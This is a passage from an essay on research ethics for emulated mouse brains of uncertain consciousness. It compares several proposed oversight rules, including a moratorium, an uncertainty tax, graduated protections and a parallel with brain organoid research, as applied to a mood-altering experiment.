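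They also object that human panels will favour humans. If each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience, insects might have about a hundred representatives for every human one. Emulations make such a scheme even harder to run, because a laboratory could increase its emulated mice's share of seats by starting more copies.

The disagreement matters less when precautions have few drawbacks. Birch's book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors intubated her for months without sedation because they wrongly assumed that she was unconscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that ordinary expected value was reason enough to sedate her, since even a small chance of such suffering outweighed the drawbacks of sedation. The same reasoning supports the sugar-water test and the early pause, which even a sceptic who puts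 the chance that the mouse is conscious at 1% could accept. Decisions are harder when a precaution would mean losing the team's data.

*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* offers a way to adjust precautions during the experiment. Its method comes from the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law whose rabbis had to decide practical cases about beings of uncertain capacity, such as who is liable when an ox gores someone. The framework has three tiers. Systems that show no outward sign of inner experience are protected as equipment. Systems that show signs such as distress, stable preferences or attempts to cope with stress get protections based on their capacities, with more for those less able to protect themselves. Systems confirmed or strongly presumed to be conscious get full moral consideration, adjusted to their capacities.

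An emulated mouse that runs from a virtual cat would be in the second tier, and perhaps in the third, where the framework tentatively places some mammals. The mouse could not understand the experiment or consent to it, which is a reason for more protection. Under the framework, researchers must also monitor the system constantly and stop immediately if new signs of experience appear, as they may in studies that enhance its capacities.

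The mood test is meant to detect distress, and it would still be useful under a rule that halts the run at the first sign of it. The first clear sign would show that the edit can cause low mood. The team would not learn how long the effect lasts or whether a weaker edit avoids it, but that is a fairly small loss when the goal is to screen out dangerous edits.

The framework's reliance on behaviour is a more serious weakness. It treats unprompted distress during sensory deprivation as the strongest evidence of consciousness, because nothing else would explain such distress in a program never trained for that situation. But a brain emulation's distress has another explanation, since the emulation copies the mechanisms that produce distress in a mouse. Its distress would mainly be evidence that the emulation works, as would a human emulation's claim to be conscious.

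A board could also make the opposite mistake and give a model too little protection because it shows no distress. Discover Magazine describes the law professor Henry Greely's concern that nobody may recognise suffering in an organoid, because it has no body to express pain with. If the team disconnected the virtual body, the emulated mouse would show no outward distress and could drop to the lowest tier, even though its brain had not changed. A board should therefore base a model's initial protection on its internal features, and use its behaviour only to add more.

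A tax would influence laboratories without forbidding anything. In a note to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad suggest taxing the creation or use of AI systems in proportion to how uncertain their moral status is, an idea they take from the excluded middle policy. They give no formula. A simple one would charge

tax = B × 4p(1 − p),

where B is the highest charge and p is the chance that the system is conscious, used here as a stand-in for moral status. The tax is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. If B is $1,000 per run, the mouse at 36% costs $922. With the lowest and highest figures from the thirteen experts, 11% and 49%, the tax would be $392 or almost exactly $1,000. Laboratories would have good reason to argue about p.

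The tax is also the same whether the mouse's run is miserable or pleasant, and it would be only $190 for a copy with a 95% chance of being conscious. Another of Bradley and Saad's proposals, which suits the mood test better, is to multiply the signs that a system has moral status by how badly its users would be treating it if it did. With a maximum of $1,000 and a 36% chance that the copy is conscious, a stressful test that scores 0.5 for mistreatment would cost $180, and a sugar-water test that scores 0.1 would cost $36. That gives the team a reason to choose the gentler method. But a company that can afford the tax may still hurt as many mice as it likes, so the tax can't replace a limit.

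### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the mood test. For the options that concern existing systems, it uses patchy rights.

| Rule | Does it allow the test? | What the board needs to know | Error it mainly risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded middle policy | No | Whether experts reasonably dispute the model's status | Losing safety data to protect something that feels nothing |
| Moratorium until 2050 | No | Whether the run might produce consciousness | The same, for clearly conscious models too |
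| Avoid valenced states | No, but it allows some models of perception and memory | Which states would feel good or bad if conscious | Losing mood research, or neglecting a conscious being without valence |
| Treat it as the original animal | Yes, under animal-research rules | What people owe a mouse, and how faithful the copy is | Too little care for a copy that suffers in unfamiliar ways |
| Proportionate precautions | Perhaps, on a panel's conditions | Whether sentience is a realistic possibility, and what could cause harm | Probably too little care, since panels favour people |
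| Tax on uncertainty | Yes, at a price | A numerical estimate of the uncertainty | Suffering caused by anyone able to pay |
| Graduated protections | Yes, until distress appears | Which behaviour counts as a sign of experience | Missing suffering that has no outward sign |
| Patchy rights | Yes, within limits | Which protections matter to the copy | Omitting a protection that it needs |

The prohibitions all risk wasting an opportunity, while the other rules mostly risk hurting the mouse. No rule requires the board to know whether the mouse is conscious, although the tax comes close because the board has to supply a number. Treating the copy as a mouse is the least demanding option, because animal committees already have working answers about living mice, though not very good ones.

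### A parallel in organoid research

Brain organoid researchers already face much of this uncertainty. Some have recorded activity in organoids that resembles that of preterm infants' brains, and others have grown organoids with cells that respond to light. Researchers also join different kinds of organoids into "assembloids", for example by connecting brain tissue to retinal tissue, to get closer to a working brain.

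McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, compares organoid researchers to blindfolded players because they can't tell whether an experiment has hurt anything. Scientists could deliberately make conscious organoids to learn what consciousness requires, then keep later organoids below that level. Or they could continue medical research and accept that some of their organoids may suffer. McKeown defends the second option because better treatments will need assembloids that are more and more like brains. For some disorders, researchers may also have to induce stress in the tissue because stress is part of what they want to treat.

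The mood test raises the same problem. McKeown also appeals to consistency, noting that society permits experiments on animals that can suffer if the benefit to people is large enough. It should therefore be willing, McKeown argues, to permit experiments on tissue that only might be able to suffer. McKeown concedes that this puts human welfare first and that the charge of speciesism is hard to refute. The argument is stronger for an emulated mouse, which could replace living mice in the same experiment.

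Research on emulated brains should not adopt one part of McKeown's position, that research plans need not require scientists to stop if consciousness appears. It may be impractical to halt living tissue in the middle of an experiment and resume later without changing it. But a laboratory can pause a digital mouse and take months to decide what to do, so it has much less excuse for carrying on.

Organoids consist of living neurons, so the views about substrate that count most heavily against a conscious emulation don't count against a conscious organoid. But organoids are far smaller than a mouse brain, and most have no senses or body. A country that banned every mouse emulation but left organoid research to ordinary review would have to explain why size and organisation matter so much more than living tissue. Metzinger's moratorium has a similar gap, since it covers only "post-biotic" systems.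 There may be a good explanation, but comparing the two fields could also lead a board to conclude that advanced assembloids need closer review.

### A fallback for the excluded middle policy

The excluded middle policy governs which models to create, while most of the rules that allow the mood test govern how to treat models that already exist. A board can therefore keep the policy as its default and apply those rules when it grants an exception or when somebody ignores the policy. The valence test would apply earlier, as a second way to clear a model. The moratorium can't serve as a fallback because it also forbids the mood test, though a board could adopt its duty to fund research. Giving the mouse no rights would conflict with the policy, which is based partly on the possibility that a disputed system matters morally.

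The mood test could reasonably count as a "truly necessary" exception of the kind Schwitzgebel would allow. No model whose consciousness status or valence is clear could reveal the same side effect, and the edit is meant to treat severe depression rather than improve the mood of people who are already cheerful.

If the board grants the exception, the team should follow at least the rules for living mice. It might begin with one edited and one unedited copy in a varied virtual environment, and give both the sugar-water test. The team would pause both runs if either copy showed a lasting loss of interest in sugar, or activity unlike any recorded in a living mouse. Someone outside the laboratory would then decide whether another pair was worth starting. If the first few pairs showed no sign of harm, the team could run more, up to a limit the board had set beforehand. The exception should end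 at that limit, and the custodian would keep the saved copies.

A fallback like this could gradually undermine the policy. Once laboratories know that they can run disputed models if they use virtual painkillers and fill in a form, more and more experiments will seem necessary. The board could resist this by publishing each exception and why no clearer model would do, and by checking afterwards whether the emulation revealed anything that the circuit models had not. If several exceptions in a row revealed nothing new, the next request should be harder to justify. Charging for each run according to its harshness would also discourage casual use.

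The fallback works for a mouse because mouse-level treatment still permits the experiment. For a human emulation, Sandberg's principle means treating the copy as a person, with all the duties of consent and care described earlier. BioEdge quotes his warning that early failures could leave many emulation "patients" who use substantial resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.
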